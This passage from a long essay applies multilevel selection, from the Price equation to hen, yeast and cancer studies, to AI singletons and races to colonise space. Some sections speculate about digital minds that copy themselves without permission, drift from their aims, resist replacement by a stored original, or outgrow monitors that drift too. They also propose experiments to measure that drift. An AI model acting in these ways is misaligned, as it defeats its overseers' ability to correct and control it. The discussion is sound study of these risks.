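| Cooperators one generation later | 32 of 42 (76 per cent) | 2 of 18 (11 per cent) | 34 of 60 (57 per cent) |

Cooperators lose ground in both groups but gain overall, because the group with more of them grows much faster.

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, derived an equation that separates these two effects. *The Price Equation Program* (Frank, 2018) gives a version for groups:

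change in the overall share = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* × Δ*p*)

Here *p* is the share of cooperators in a group, Δ*p* is the change in that share, and *w* is the group's growth relative to the average. The first term, a covariance, measures the extent to which groups with more cooperators grow faster. The second is the average change within groups, weighted by *w*.

In the example, individuals leave 3 offspring on average. Members of the first group average 4.2, so its *w* is 1.4, and the second group's is 0.6. The first term is +12 percentage points and the second is −5.3, which add up to the rise from 50 to 56.7 per cent.

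The Price equation is true by definition. Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that it defines selection and does not predict what will happen. Martins and Nomura (2026), who review 94 studies in *Beyond formal equivalence*, emphasise that it also doesn't identify causes. For example, suppose fast deer escape wolves no matter which deer they live with. A herd with more fast deer will grow more, and the equation will show a difference between herds, even though living in a herd helped none of the deer.

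### Why the gain does not last

If the two groups stay separate and keep growing by the same rules, the cooperators' success is brief.

| Generation | Cooperators in the first group | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 76 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 3 | 66 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 6 | 45 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 10 | 9 per cent | 9 per cent |

By the third generation, the first group makes up about 96 per cent of the population and can gain little more at the second group's expense. Its success removes the competition between groups that favoured cooperation, while defectors inside it go on outbreeding cooperators.

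Cooperators can keep gaining if new groups form regularly and cooperators tend to end up in the same groups. The next table shows the effect of this sorting over a single generation, which again starts with ten cooperators among twenty individuals.

| Cooperators in each group | Change between groups | Change within groups | Cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | −8.3 points | 42 per cent |
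| 8 and 2 | +12 points | −5.3 points | 57 per cent |
| 10 and 0 | +33.3 points | 0 | 83 per cent |

*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* describes the same effect in general terms. When similar individuals group together, as when relatives live together, selection has more variation to act on between groups and less within them.

Suppressing cheating also works. A punishment that cost each defector one offspring would stop the decline within both groups.

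Without such help, group selection works only under demanding conditions. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups*, a report on experiments with quail, lists small groups, close relatedness, few migrants and the complete extinction of failed groups. It notes that most biologists think this combination is too rare to explain much cooperation in nature. Large modern states meet hardly any of these conditions, but they can still punish cheats, and people can copy a successful neighbouring state's institutions without being related to anyone there.

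### How larger units restrain their parts

Several times in the history of life, units that had lived and reproduced separately became parts of something larger. Biologists call these events the major evolutionary transitions. Stewart lists the main ones: molecular processes joined to form simple cells, simple cells formed the complex cells of animals and plants, complex cells formed bodies, and some animals formed societies.

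Each new unit had to limit competition among its parts. Gardner's account suggests that a unit can do this by reducing either how much its parts vary in a trait or how strongly that trait affects their success. The strength of selection is the product of these two quantities, so selection within a group stops if either falls to zero.

Sexual reproduction limits what a gene can gain at its neighbours' expense. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each of the two versions of a gene normally has an even chance of getting into each one. A gene therefore does best by helping the whole body to reproduce. Some genes, however, have a better than even chance. Male mice with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype can pass it to more than 90 per cent of their offspring, because it disables sperm that lack it. Males with two copies are typically sterile or die before birth, which helps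 to keep the haplotype rare.

Bodies also limit genetic variation among their cells. Most animals begin life as a single fertilised egg, a stage biologists call a single-cell bottleneck, so their cells start with the same genes. A skin cell leaves no descendants after the body dies, but the eggs or sperm it protects carry the same genes. Mutations still occur as the body grows, but the next generation starts from one cell again. A harmful mutation is therefore either not passed on or present in every cell of the new body, in which case selection between bodies can remove it.

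Insect colonies can't rely on identical genes to prevent competition, and many use policing instead. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs that would develop into males, but other workers find and eat most of these eggs, so a worker gains little by laying them.

These restraints took a long time to evolve, and the groups that failed to develop them have mostly vanished. Ronn, in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, suggests that this survivorship bias makes cooperation look easier than it is. The record of multicellular life fits this. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues, 2023) reports that cells have evolved to live in groups more than 50 times, but complex bodies have appeared in only five lineages: animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae. All five develop from cells that stay together after dividing, rather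 than from separate cells that gather. This doesn't prove that the bottleneck made the difference, because such clonal groups also evolved more often in water, and gathering groups more often on land.

### Breeding hens by the cage

A breeder can choose the level at which selection acts. In a crowded cage, the hen that lays the most eggs may do so partly by pecking her neighbours or keeping them from food. A farmer who breeds from the best individual layers may therefore produce more aggressive hens.

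In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) selected whole families instead. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, Muir housed each father's daughters together in one cage and bred from the family or rejected it based on how its hens had done as a group.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68 per cent | 8.8 per cent |
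| Average days survived in a year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs a year per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens living alone, 9.1 per cent of which died. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation.

Muir's comparison group was unselected, so these figures do not show what breeding from the best individuals would have done. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment with Japanese quail that did make that comparison. Researchers bred two lines for higher weight at six weeks while restricting the birds' access to food. In the first line they counted only the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight, and in the second they also counted the effect on its cage-mates. After 23 rounds of selection, the second line had gained about half a gram per round,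 while the first had gained nothing and more of its birds were dying.

*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, a review, reports similar results in flour beetles and thale cress. Selecting whole groups changed the beetles' population size and the cress's leaf area, while selecting individuals changed neither.

These experiments are good evidence that selection between groups can quickly produce peaceful behaviour within them. But peace within Muir's cages depended on severe competition between them, since Muir discarded whole families. Muir also chose the purpose this peace served, whereas nobody breeds states or civilisations in this way.

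People can deliberately shift competition from individuals to groups. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* argues that rewarding groups instead of individuals gives colleagues a stake in one another's success. Scientists in the same laboratory would have less reason to undermine each other, but they would have just as much reason to undermine other laboratories.

### Yeast that evolves in clusters

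Laboratory yeast lets researchers watch the early stages of a transition to multicellular life. Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells, but deleting the gene *ACE2* keeps new cells attached to their parents, forming branching clusters known as snowflake yeast. The cells in a branch all descend from one cell, so when the branch breaks off and starts a new cluster, that cluster's cells are usually all one clone. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* points out that the clusters need no special defences against cheats because their shape already keeps genetic conflict low.

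Pentz and colleagues compared snowflake yeast with "floc" yeast, whose sticky cells clump with any other sticky cells nearby. They kept 20 populations of each for 24 weeks. Every day the yeast grew for 24 hours, which favoured cells that divided quickly, and the researchers then selected whatever sank fastest, which favoured large groups. At the end, they tested the evolved yeast in competition with its ancestors.

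| Advantage over ancestors | Snowflake yeast | Floc yeast |
|---|---|---|
| While growing | 5.5 per cent | 24 per cent |
| While sinking | 28 per cent | 3 per cent, which could be chance |

Evolved floc yeast sank 12 times as fast as its ancestors when each was alone. But when the two were mixed, the evolved cells stuck to their competitors and carried them down too. Every cell in the clump benefited, so selection mainly improved individual cells. In snowflake yeast, the benefit went to close copies of the cells that produced it, and selection mainly improved the groups. But because snowflake yeast grew clonally, a useful mutation stayed in a few clusters, and chance could easily eliminate them all.

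A longer experiment has followed snowflake yeast under the same kind of daily selection for size. *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports on its first 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations. Clusters that lived without oxygen became about 20,000 times larger within 600 days. All ten populations in the study doubled their set of chromosomes within the first 50 to 100 days, which made their cells bigger, and they kept the extra set.

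Doubled genomes are usually unstable in yeast, so Tong and colleagues tested whether selection was maintaining them. They took yeast from day 1,000 and reversed the selection pressure, growing 40 populations for 70 days (about 500 generations) in conditions that favoured small clusters. Most evolved smaller clusters, and 22 lost some of the extra DNA that their ancestors had kept for thousands of generations.

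Another problem for very large clusters is that nutrients can't diffuse quickly enough to their inner cells. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (2025) reports that the cells' own metabolism sets the surrounding liquid moving, which lets the clusters keep growing exponentially without a new organ.

The yeast experiments show how competition can move from cells to groups. They are weaker evidence of how groups control cheats, since clonal clusters contain few of them. The reversal experiment also concerned size rather than cooperation itself. Still, it raises the question of what would replace competition between units in maintaining a unit's internal order once that unit had no rivals.

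### When cells defect

Cancer is renewed competition among the cells of a body. A mutation lets a cell divide when it should not, its descendants multiply, and further mutations help some of them spread or avoid the immune system. Ronn describes this as selection for uncontrolled growth that eventually destroys the host. The process requires no foresight, and the cells that outgrow the others usually die with the body.

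Tumours occur in fish, birds, mammals and clams. Plants get them too, but their tumours rarely spread because rigid walls hold the cells in place.

Elephants seem to die of cancer less often than people do, even though they weigh about sixty times as much and so have more cells that could defect. If a person had a 40 per cent chance of getting cancer in a lifetime, and every elephant cell carried the same risk as a human one, almost no elephant would escape it. One likely reason elephants do better is a gene called *TP53*, which makes damaged cells stop dividing or die. Elephants carry about 20 copies for every one that humans carry.

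Large units can therefore be safer than small ones if they have strong enough defences. But elephants evolved their defences against cancer because individuals with weaker defences left fewer offspring. Cancer is most common late in life, when a body's defences make less difference to how many offspring it leaves.

A few cancers outlive their hosts. One passes between dogs when they mate and has outlived the dog it began in by thousands of years. Another spreads when Tasmanian devils bite each other and has killed most of the devils in some areas.

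### Stronger groups, costlier fights

Preventing defection within groups can make competition between them more wasteful. Suppose two groups of ten compete for a prize worth 100, which the winners will share equally. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. A member who spends 1 more bears the full cost but receives only a tenth of the benefit to the group, so members who decide separately spend very little. A coordinated group spends whatever is best for its members as a whole. The table shows the first group's expected winnings minus its spending.

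| | Second group uncoordinated | Second group coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| **First group uncoordinated** | 47.5 | 8.3 |
| **First group coordinated** | 82.6 | 25 |

When the members of each group coordinate, they escape a prisoner's dilemma with one another but put their groups in one. Each group does better by coordinating, whatever the other does, but when both coordinate, each spends 25 on the contest instead of 2.5 and ends up with 25 instead of 47.5.

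The example leaves out the other benefits of coordination. If coordination also let each group produce goods worth 30, each would have 55, more than before. Coordinated groups can also negotiate more easily, and these two would each gain another 25 if they agreed to divide the prize without a contest. Whether cooperation merely moves the waste to a higher level therefore depends on how much of that cooperation goes into fighting and whether the larger groups can make agreements with each other.

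Competition could keep moving up in this way until only one unit, a singleton, remained. Any further competition would then have to come from inside it.

### Competition inside a singleton

Even a singleton needs courts, factories and laboratories, and perhaps billions of digital minds to run them. These parts will differ. If some differences help a department get a larger budget or a mind make more copies of itself, the parts are already under selection, even if every part obeys the law.

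Millidge compares the worst outcome to cancer. If AIs merged into an enormous mind, which he calls a "super-mind", some of its parts might begin to reproduce for their own benefit instead of the whole's. The super-mind's defence against this "mind cancer" would be whatever methods it used to keep its parts' goals in line with its own.

How the super-mind formed could strongly affect whether its parts compete. If it grew by copying one mind, it would resemble snowflake yeast, whose cells share their genes. If it formed by merging many different AIs, it would be more like floc yeast, and parts with different aims could exploit one another. Millidge also considers a looser arrangement, based on slime moulds, in which separate minds would gather for a common purpose and then disperse. Such minds would be hard to police because they would spend part of their time as independent competitors.

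The comparison with bodies is incomplete, because competition among a vast number of bodies tested and improved their defences against cancer, and each failure harmed only one body. A singleton would have no rivals, so it would have to design its defences in advance or learn from small failures before a large one occurred. Unlike evolution, it could plan ahead, run simulations and divide itself into regions to try different methods.

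Distance makes supervision harder. Millidge points out that a mind cannot think as a single unit faster than signals can cross it. A mind the size of the Earth might think about as fast as a person, while one spread around a star might have one thought every few minutes. The nearest star system is more than four light-years away, so sending a question there and getting an answer would take over eight years.

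Suppose part of a colony 100 light-years away starts to copy itself without permission and doubles every ten years. The centre won't find out for a century, and nothing it sends can arrive for another century. By then the rebels will have doubled 20 times, to about a million times their original number.

The centre would therefore need local enforcers, such as the nightwatchmen that Forethought proposes. It could rely on them only if they kept their original aims, and Millidge argues that the rate at which successors diverge determines how large a realm with coherent values can be. A mind that expected its distant probes to diverge too much might not send them, much as Hanson expects a world government to be tempted to ban distant settlement.

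### Could exact copying prevent it?

Cancer begins with copying errors, and machines can avoid most of these. Suppose a colony stores three copies of its basic instructions and regularly compares them. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a particular place between checks, a majority vote will fail there only if two copies go wrong, which has a chance of about 3 in a trillion. More copies would reduce it further. This is partly why Assadi, and Finnveden and colleagues, expect digital minds to keep their goals far longer than living things can.

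How much accurate copying helps depends on the number of copies and on what a defector can gain. Suppose defectors, minds that stray from the original aims, multiply 1 per cent faster per generation than faithful ones. If one in a million faithful minds strays in each generation, defectors will outnumber the faithful after about 930 generations. If only one in a trillion strays, this takes about 2,300 generations, provided there are enough minds for some to stray. In a very large population, copying a million times more accurately makes cooperation last only two and a half times as long.

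In a smaller population, accurate copying can solve the problem. If each of a million minds has a one-in-a-trillion chance of straying per generation, the chance that any of them will stray in 1,000 generations is about 1 in 1,000. A singleton could therefore protect itself by limiting its numbers and copying carefully. It could also remove the 1 per cent advantage by deciding centrally who may be copied, which would keep defectors rare as long as this control held.

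As Bostrom warns, even perfectly copied minds would change as they learned. If one ran a mine and another a court, they might come to interpret the same instructions differently. Designers could limit this drift by regularly replacing each mind with the stored original. But a mind that had already acquired other aims would have a reason to resist replacement, and minds that resisted successfully would be the ones that remained.

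Nobody yet knows how large these effects would be in advanced AI systems, but researchers could begin to measure them. They could have one system help to train its successor, have the successor train the next, and repeat this for a hundred generations without human correction. A fixed set of tests, hidden from the systems, would show how far their aims had moved. The researchers would need at least three versions of the experiment:

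- In the first, they would choose successors at random, to measure drift without selection.
- In the second, they would keep the successors that gained the most resources, to find out whether competition pushes aims in a particular direction.
- In the third, they would add monitors copied from the original system, to see whether these detect changes and whether the monitors themselves change.

Comparing these with a line of exact copies that keep learning from different tasks would separate the effects of retraining from those of experience. If aims changed little even under strong selection, and changed less as the systems became more capable, the comparison with cancer would be much weaker. If aims moved steadily towards gaining resources and the monitors drifted with the systems they watched, a singleton could not assume that defeating its last rival had ended competition.

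## Whether speed and attack pay in space

A singleton that had defeated every rival on Earth could still face new ones in space, either its own colonists or aliens. How much they would damage one another depends largely on physics. If extra speed takes a lot of resources and brings little advantage, settlers have no reason to use up whole star systems to get ahead. If holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, latecomers have little reason to attack.

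### How small a handicap must be

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start spreading through an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would compete almost exactly as well, because they could travel at nearly full speed until they reached the farthest galaxies and create happy lives afterwards. His argument applies the strategy-stealing assumption to space.

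The Eudaimonians' probes are handicapped only by the extra instructions they carry. A probe that can cross space and build more probes already needs an AI, star maps and a library of technology. Instructions for what to do at the end might add a billionth to that data, and the data makes up little of the probe's mass. Shulman guessed that this might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall about four days behind, and chance events such as collisions would matter far more than that delay.

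The handicap does have to be tiny. Suppose two civilisations start a distance *s* apart, and one is slower by a small fraction *ε*. The faster one eventually surrounds the slower one, whose territory extends roughly *s*/*ε* from home. If they start 10 light-years apart, a handicap of one in a million would confine the Eudaimonians to within about 10 million light-years of home, a region containing only the nearest galaxies. A handicap of one in a trillion would move that limit to 10 trillion light-years, which is farther than anyone could travel. Because space is expanding, even a probe moving at almost the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are now within about 15 billion light-years. At that starting distance, Shulman's argument works if the handicap is below about one in 1.5 billion. He accepts that any handicap would be fatal in a universe with endless resources within reach.

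Burning resources for speed might give the Locusts a larger advantage. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to do the same at first, because a galaxy burned early could help them claim many others. As the universe filled up, there would be less left to claim, and they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached. Hanson agrees that patient settlers could follow this strategy, but thinks it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

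### Reaching other galaxies from one star

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could use the energy of one star to launch probes to every galaxy it can reach. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn about half of it into mirrors orbiting the Sun. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power from each batch of mirrors to mine material for the next. If it took five years to turn mined material into working mirrors, the job would take 31 years, and most of the mining would happen in the last four.

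Electromagnetic guns would then launch the probes. Each probe would carry a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket to slow it down on arrival.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.5 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.8 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
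| Antimatter | 0.99 | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Nobody has built a 30-gram machine like this. If it weighed 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years, still a very short time on a cosmic scale.

Under this plan, one launch reaches the galaxies and a second reaches the stars within them, so any colony is at most two steps from the original civilisation. Hanson's settlers make many short hops, and selection acts at each one. Suppose 1 per cent of colonies are reckless and each founds twice as many new colonies as the others. Reckless colonies make up about 4 per cent of the total after two generations and more than 99.9 per cent after 20. Because their plan has so few steps, Armstrong and Sandberg see no tendency towards waste in it. Selection could still act before the launch, on who gets to send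 the probes and what they want.

The plan's weakest assumptions concern rocket efficiency and dust. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy an unshielded probe. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes would have to set out for each one that reached the most distant galaxies. If large grains were ten times as common, that number would rise to 31 to the tenth power, or about 820 trillion.

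*[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* disputes the assumption that probes would coast, and proposes probes that gather material and multiply on the way, so that they reach a whole galaxy at once. They could overtake coasting probes launched thousands of years earlier, which would still need tens of thousands of years to spread across a large galaxy. Whole societies might live on board, competing to go faster and using most of the matter they passed as rocket fuel. One reader objected that the probes would need a huge amount of energy to bring everything they collected up to their own speed. Detours to find material would also take time. A route only 0.9 per cent longer cancels the benefit of going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed.

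### What a little more speed costs

The kinetic energy of a probe of mass *m* moving at speed *v* is

(*γ* − 1) × *mc*², where *γ* = 1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

and *c* is the speed of light. At 0.99 of light speed *γ* is 7.1, and at 0.999 it is 22.4. The increase multiplies the energy per kilogram by 3.5 and saves about 9 million years on a journey of a billion light-years, if we ignore the expansion of space.

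The total resources needed rise faster, because a faster probe needs more fuel to stop and can be destroyed by smaller dust grains. The next table extends Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter design to higher speeds, keeping their assumptions about dust and the probe's cross-section. The last two columns are rough estimates.

| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Arrival behind light after a billion light-years | Probes needed for each of the farthest galaxies | Sunlight needed to reach every galaxy |
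|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 million years | 31 | 2 hours |
| 0.999 | 1 million years | 17,000 | 2 years |
| 0.9999 | 100,000 years | 200 billion | 500 million years |

At 0.99999 of light speed, the probes would together outweigh all the stars in the Milky Way. The practical limit for direct flights by unshielded probes is therefore close to 0.9999. Better shields would raise this limit, and so would stopping on the way, since the risk grows exponentially with distance. A flight at 0.9999 split into ten equal hops would need only about 14 probes per hop. But it would also create ten generations of colonies, giving selection more time to act.

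These figures support part of each side's case. A probe already travelling at 0.99 of light speed can save at most 10 million years in a billion by going faster, however much energy it uses, so racing soon stops making the settled universe noticeably larger. But a small lead can still decide who owns it. If two civilisations start 10 light-years apart and travel at 0.99 and 0.999 of light speed, the slower one will get no farther than about 1,100 light-years from home, and avoiding that would be well worth two years of sunlight.

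### What rivals would burn

*Space races* examines how two such rivals would behave if they could turn matter entirely into energy. If a rival makes a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and uses the rest as fuel to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Using half the resources as fuel gives 87 per cent of light speed, and using 90 per cent gives 99.5 per cent.

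If two groups start at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins everything, because it can use its extra resources to send a faster probe to every target its rival chooses. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but the richer group could do the same, so the poorer group's best hope is to keep its plans secret.

The fastest strategy may be to expand nearby first. In one example, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends probes that reach a region 200 light-years away in 240 years. A second group's probes would take 361 years if sent at the same time. If the second group first collects resources from nearby stars, it can send faster probes that arrive after a total of 214 years. Spending less than seven years collecting resources gains too little, and spending more than 40 gives the first group too large a lead.

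Waiting for better engines can help too. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth delaying launch by a year. Rivals might therefore wait until their technology stopped improving, although a poorer group would be tempted to leave early and in secret.

*Space races* concludes that very fast settlement would use only a small share of the resources within reach, with two possible exceptions. Settlers might send huge numbers of probes through dangerous dust, and rivals who had reached the speed limit might send more and more probes, each for another chance to arrive first.

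In a 2026 online exchange under a post by Wei Dai, participants developed the second possibility. One side argued that settlers could send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed using a tiny fraction of their resources, so using more would gain them nothing. The other replied that once rivals can't go any faster, they can still use extra resources to build more colony ships and warships.

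A simple game illustrates the reply. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of the first galaxy, and they divide the second in proportion to what they burned. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with

0.5 − *a* + *a* / (*a* + *b*)

When each player burns a quarter of the first galaxy, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Together they destroy half of that galaxy and split the second equally, a split they could have had without burning anything. If ten players each own a tenth of the first galaxy, they burn 90 per cent of it.

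The game assumes that burning more always wins a larger share. If extra ships stopped helping once each player had burned a thousandth of a galaxy, players would stop burning at that point. The game also assumes that players can burn a galaxy quickly. A race across the Milky Way might last 100,000 years, and the Sun will shine for about 10 billion years in total. Racers who could use only starlight would consume about a hundred-thousandth of the energy the stars will ever give out, which is less than one part in 100 million of the energy in the stars' mass. Racers who could feed stars into small black holes and collect the radiation might use far more.

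One participant in the exchange pointed out that Hanson never estimates what fraction of resources the race would destroy, and now gives about a 30 per cent chance that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of the galaxy's resources. Astronomers could reduce the uncertainty by measuring how many large dust grains lie between galaxies, which determines how far a single hop can go. Physicists could reduce it further by working out how quickly a star's energy can be extracted, which determines how much energy is available to burn while the race lasts.

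### Attack and defence

Assadi thinks a strong defensive advantage could prevent an evolutionary future, because it would let settlers who lose a race keep what they have already claimed.

Distance helps defenders. They have a star's energy and materials close by, while attackers must send everything across light-years. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago. Its weapons will take at least another century to arrive, and it must plan for whatever defences exist by then. It must then wait another century to learn whether the weapons worked, and survivors could rebuild in the meantime. Defenders can also scatter dust in the path of approaching ships. At 99 per cent of light speed, a milligram of dust strikes with the energy of about 130 tonnes of TNT.

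*Space races* assumes that nobody can profitably seize resources once someone has claimed them, because the owners could destroy the resources first. This threat would not deter attackers who wanted something else, such as the defenders' deaths.

High speeds also help attackers. A one-kilogram projectile at 99 per cent of light speed carries as much energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT, and it follows closely behind the light from its launch. A target 100 light-years away has at most a year's warning. At 99.9 per cent of light speed the warning shrinks to 37 days, and a laser beam gives none.

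Small targets might survive by moving unpredictably. In the discussion of Carlsmith's talk, a commenter suggested that the most efficient structures might be too large to do this. Their owners would then have to choose between efficiency and safety, and defence could take a great deal of resources even if it usually worked. Armstrong and Sandberg's thin mirrors would be fragile, but there would be many separate ones, and their owners might replace them within decades.

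Two writers expect settled space to be violent. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would evolve into different species with different values and live too far apart for any government to keep the peace. Each species would have reason to fear the others and consider striking first. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in the 2020 book *Dark Skies*, warns that expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely. For example, people who learned to divert asteroids away from Earth could also aim them at it.

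In a 2019 reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that this picture of a war of all against all is badly flawed. He thought taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Distance also weakens Torres's argument, because the delays that stop a government from policing distant star systems also make conquest difficult. Fear could still lead to attacks meant only to destroy, but an attacker would have to eliminate every part of a civilisation that could retaliate. Deudney's warning is harder to dismiss within the solar system, where weapons could arrive in days or months and early colonies would depend on fragile habitats.

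Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that space favours defence. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on his talk, puts the chance at about 80 per cent, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can protect them from others with little effort. From this he estimates that leaving locusts entirely unrestrained would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

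That estimate assumes that locusts would take nearly everything if attacking were worthwhile and cause almost no loss if it weren't. But even if strong defences made attacking not worthwhile, locusts could reach empty galaxies first and use the same defences to keep them. If they held a tenth of all resources in that case, the expected loss would rise to 28 per cent.

Greenblatt separately considers vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space that Forethought's nightwatchmen would guard against. He gives about a 40 per cent chance that a civilisation could trigger it. If someone eventually does so in half the cases where it is possible, and this is independent of whether attack is worthwhile, the original 20 per cent loss becomes 36 per cent. Nobody could defend against such a collapse, so defences against ordinary weapons would not be enough to make space safe, even if they took few resources.

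Strong defences might preserve good values where they already exist, but they could also protect terrible societies. Another commenter on the talk noted that if one region began causing suffering on a vast scale, its neighbours could not win a war to stop it.

Better physics could settle much of this dispute. A full theory of particles and forces might show whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay. Engineers could calculate whether efficient structures can dodge attacks, how much dust it takes to stop a projectile, and how long a new colony needs to build defences. That build time matters because a rival could arrive only a few years after the first settlers, before their defences were ready.

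### Meeting other civilisations

Humans and their descendants might agree to settle space slowly and peacefully, but the agreement would not bind aliens. If aliens had kept competing, the race that humanity had stopped could start again between civilisations.

The grabby aliens model of Hanson, Martin and colleagues estimates when this might happen. The estimate depends on how many unlikely steps life must take before it can spread through space, how often expanding civilisations appear, and how fast they expand. If there are several unlikely steps, most civilisations should appear long after ours, on planets that stay habitable for much longer than Earth. In the model, humans are so early because expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no room for latecomers. The model's estimates are that these civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume,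 and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet an expanding civilisation 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

Carlsmith calls this reasoning "very fancy" and guesses that life is too rare for us to meet anyone. But he accepts that a civilisation that had limited its own competition would lose to fully grown power-seekers, or end up in a wasteful arms race with them.

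If the aliens are far away, slowing down at home would lose us little territory. If their nearest territory starts a billion light-years from ours, and both civilisations expand at almost the speed of light from the same moment, they would meet halfway. If ours waited a million years to agree on rules, the border would be half a million light-years closer to us, a loss of 0.1 per cent of the distance. Expanding at 0.99 of light speed while the aliens expanded at 0.999 would lose us about 0.5 per cent. But a rival starting only 10 light-years away with that same speed advantage would reach almost everything before us. Preventing a race at home therefore matters far more than preparing for one with distant aliens, unless the aliens can also take territory that people have already settled.

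*Space races* suggests aiming for distances close to the typical spacing between civilisations, because nearer regions contain less and other civilisations will probably claim more distant ones first. If civilisations are so rare that the expansion of space would keep them from ever meeting, there is no race with aliens.

Fear of such a race might still drive expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that civilisations that would all prefer an unsettled universe might each claim it to stop the others from taking it. A government might also send police probes to most galaxies to stop its own dissidents from escaping to them. Neither would need to use what it claimed, so such competition could spread guards across the universe while leaving nearly all of its resources intact.

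Astronomers could test some of these ideas. If they found life on Mars or a moon of Saturn that began independently of life on Earth, the first step would look easy, which would make Carlsmith's guess less likely, though later steps might still be hard. If planets around small, long-lived stars turned out to be uninhabitable, humans would no longer seem so early, which would weaken the case for the grabby model. Large regions of altered galaxies would be direct evidence of expanding civilisations.

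## Whether competition keeps or discards what people value

A civilisation that had spread across millions of galaxies would have to be very good at engineering, but it might contain nothing that people value. Good things could survive there in two ways. Competitors might win resources first and use them for happy lives afterwards, as the strategy-stealing assumption predicts, or they might need some good things in order to win. The second way matters most if the first fails, as it would with locusts, which never plan to use resources for happy lives.

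Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a parent who hires a security guard. The guard does the work, the parent's love gives the work its purpose, and the child is what the parent values. A fully competitive world would certainly contain guards. If it contained no parents or children, its worth would depend on whether the guards had lives worth living.

### What a locust world would contain

Carlsmith argued that competition would push locusts to become more intelligent, since they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep up with one another. He therefore warned against picturing them as mindless goo. An audience member replied that a superintelligence might find it most efficient to start a simple blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith accepted that unintelligent locusts were possible, but expected them to struggle against intelligent rivals.

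Without consciousness, nobody could enjoy anything else that people value. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether every agent that can model itself and examine its own thoughts has some degree of experience. If so, a locust world would contain a lot of it. But self-monitoring might work without experience, and the uploads in Bostrom's scenario hand over more and more of their thinking to rented modules, until perhaps nobody is conscious. Even if reflective minds are all conscious, competition might preserve very few of them. If running a galaxy takes one reflective mind and a trillion unreflective machines, there might be only one conscious mind left in it.

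Pleasure may come with agency if it is what getting one's way feels like, though Carlsmith finds this harder to believe. Selection also acts on what minds do, regardless of how they feel. Assadi suggests that digital minds might work better if they enjoyed their work more, or if they were more afraid of doing it badly. If both produced the same output, competition would not favour joy. A competitor that stayed content after one success might also stop trying, so selection would probably keep satisfaction brief.

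Carlsmith is not convinced by people who hope that beauty will survive because it comes from good design. A gazelle is beautiful even though natural selection shaped it only to live and breed, but people also design missiles and factories for function, and the results are not especially beautiful. Art might last if competitors still had to prove their qualities through displays that took a lot of resources, but Bostrom notes that these displays could be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

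There is a stronger case that competition would preserve knowledge. Travel between galaxies requires physics, and it helps to understand one's rivals. But competitors need only the knowledge that helps them compete. They would have little use for the history of an extinct species, and they would gain nothing from further research once it stopped improving their technology.

Millidge argues, in discussing the origins of human affection, that kindness between partners of similar strength can help both. That reason for kindness disappears when one of them has nothing to offer. At the 2025 workshop where Carlsmith spoke, the researcher Richard Ngo proposed aiming for relations between unequal beings that resemble those between parents and children. Selection favoured parental care because children carry their parents' genes. Humans would pass on nothing comparable for an AI, so somebody would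 have to build in that kind of care deliberately and protect it from competitors that lacked it.

A locust world might at least be varied. People dislike the idea of a universe full of paperclips partly because it is repetitive, whereas competitors keep adapting to one another. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about markets. In its mathematical model, producers who compete for customers or attention gain by offering something unique, so competition selects for a range of different AI models. Locusts that all wanted the same energy and metal would have less reason to differ, though they might still specialise in different ways of getting them.

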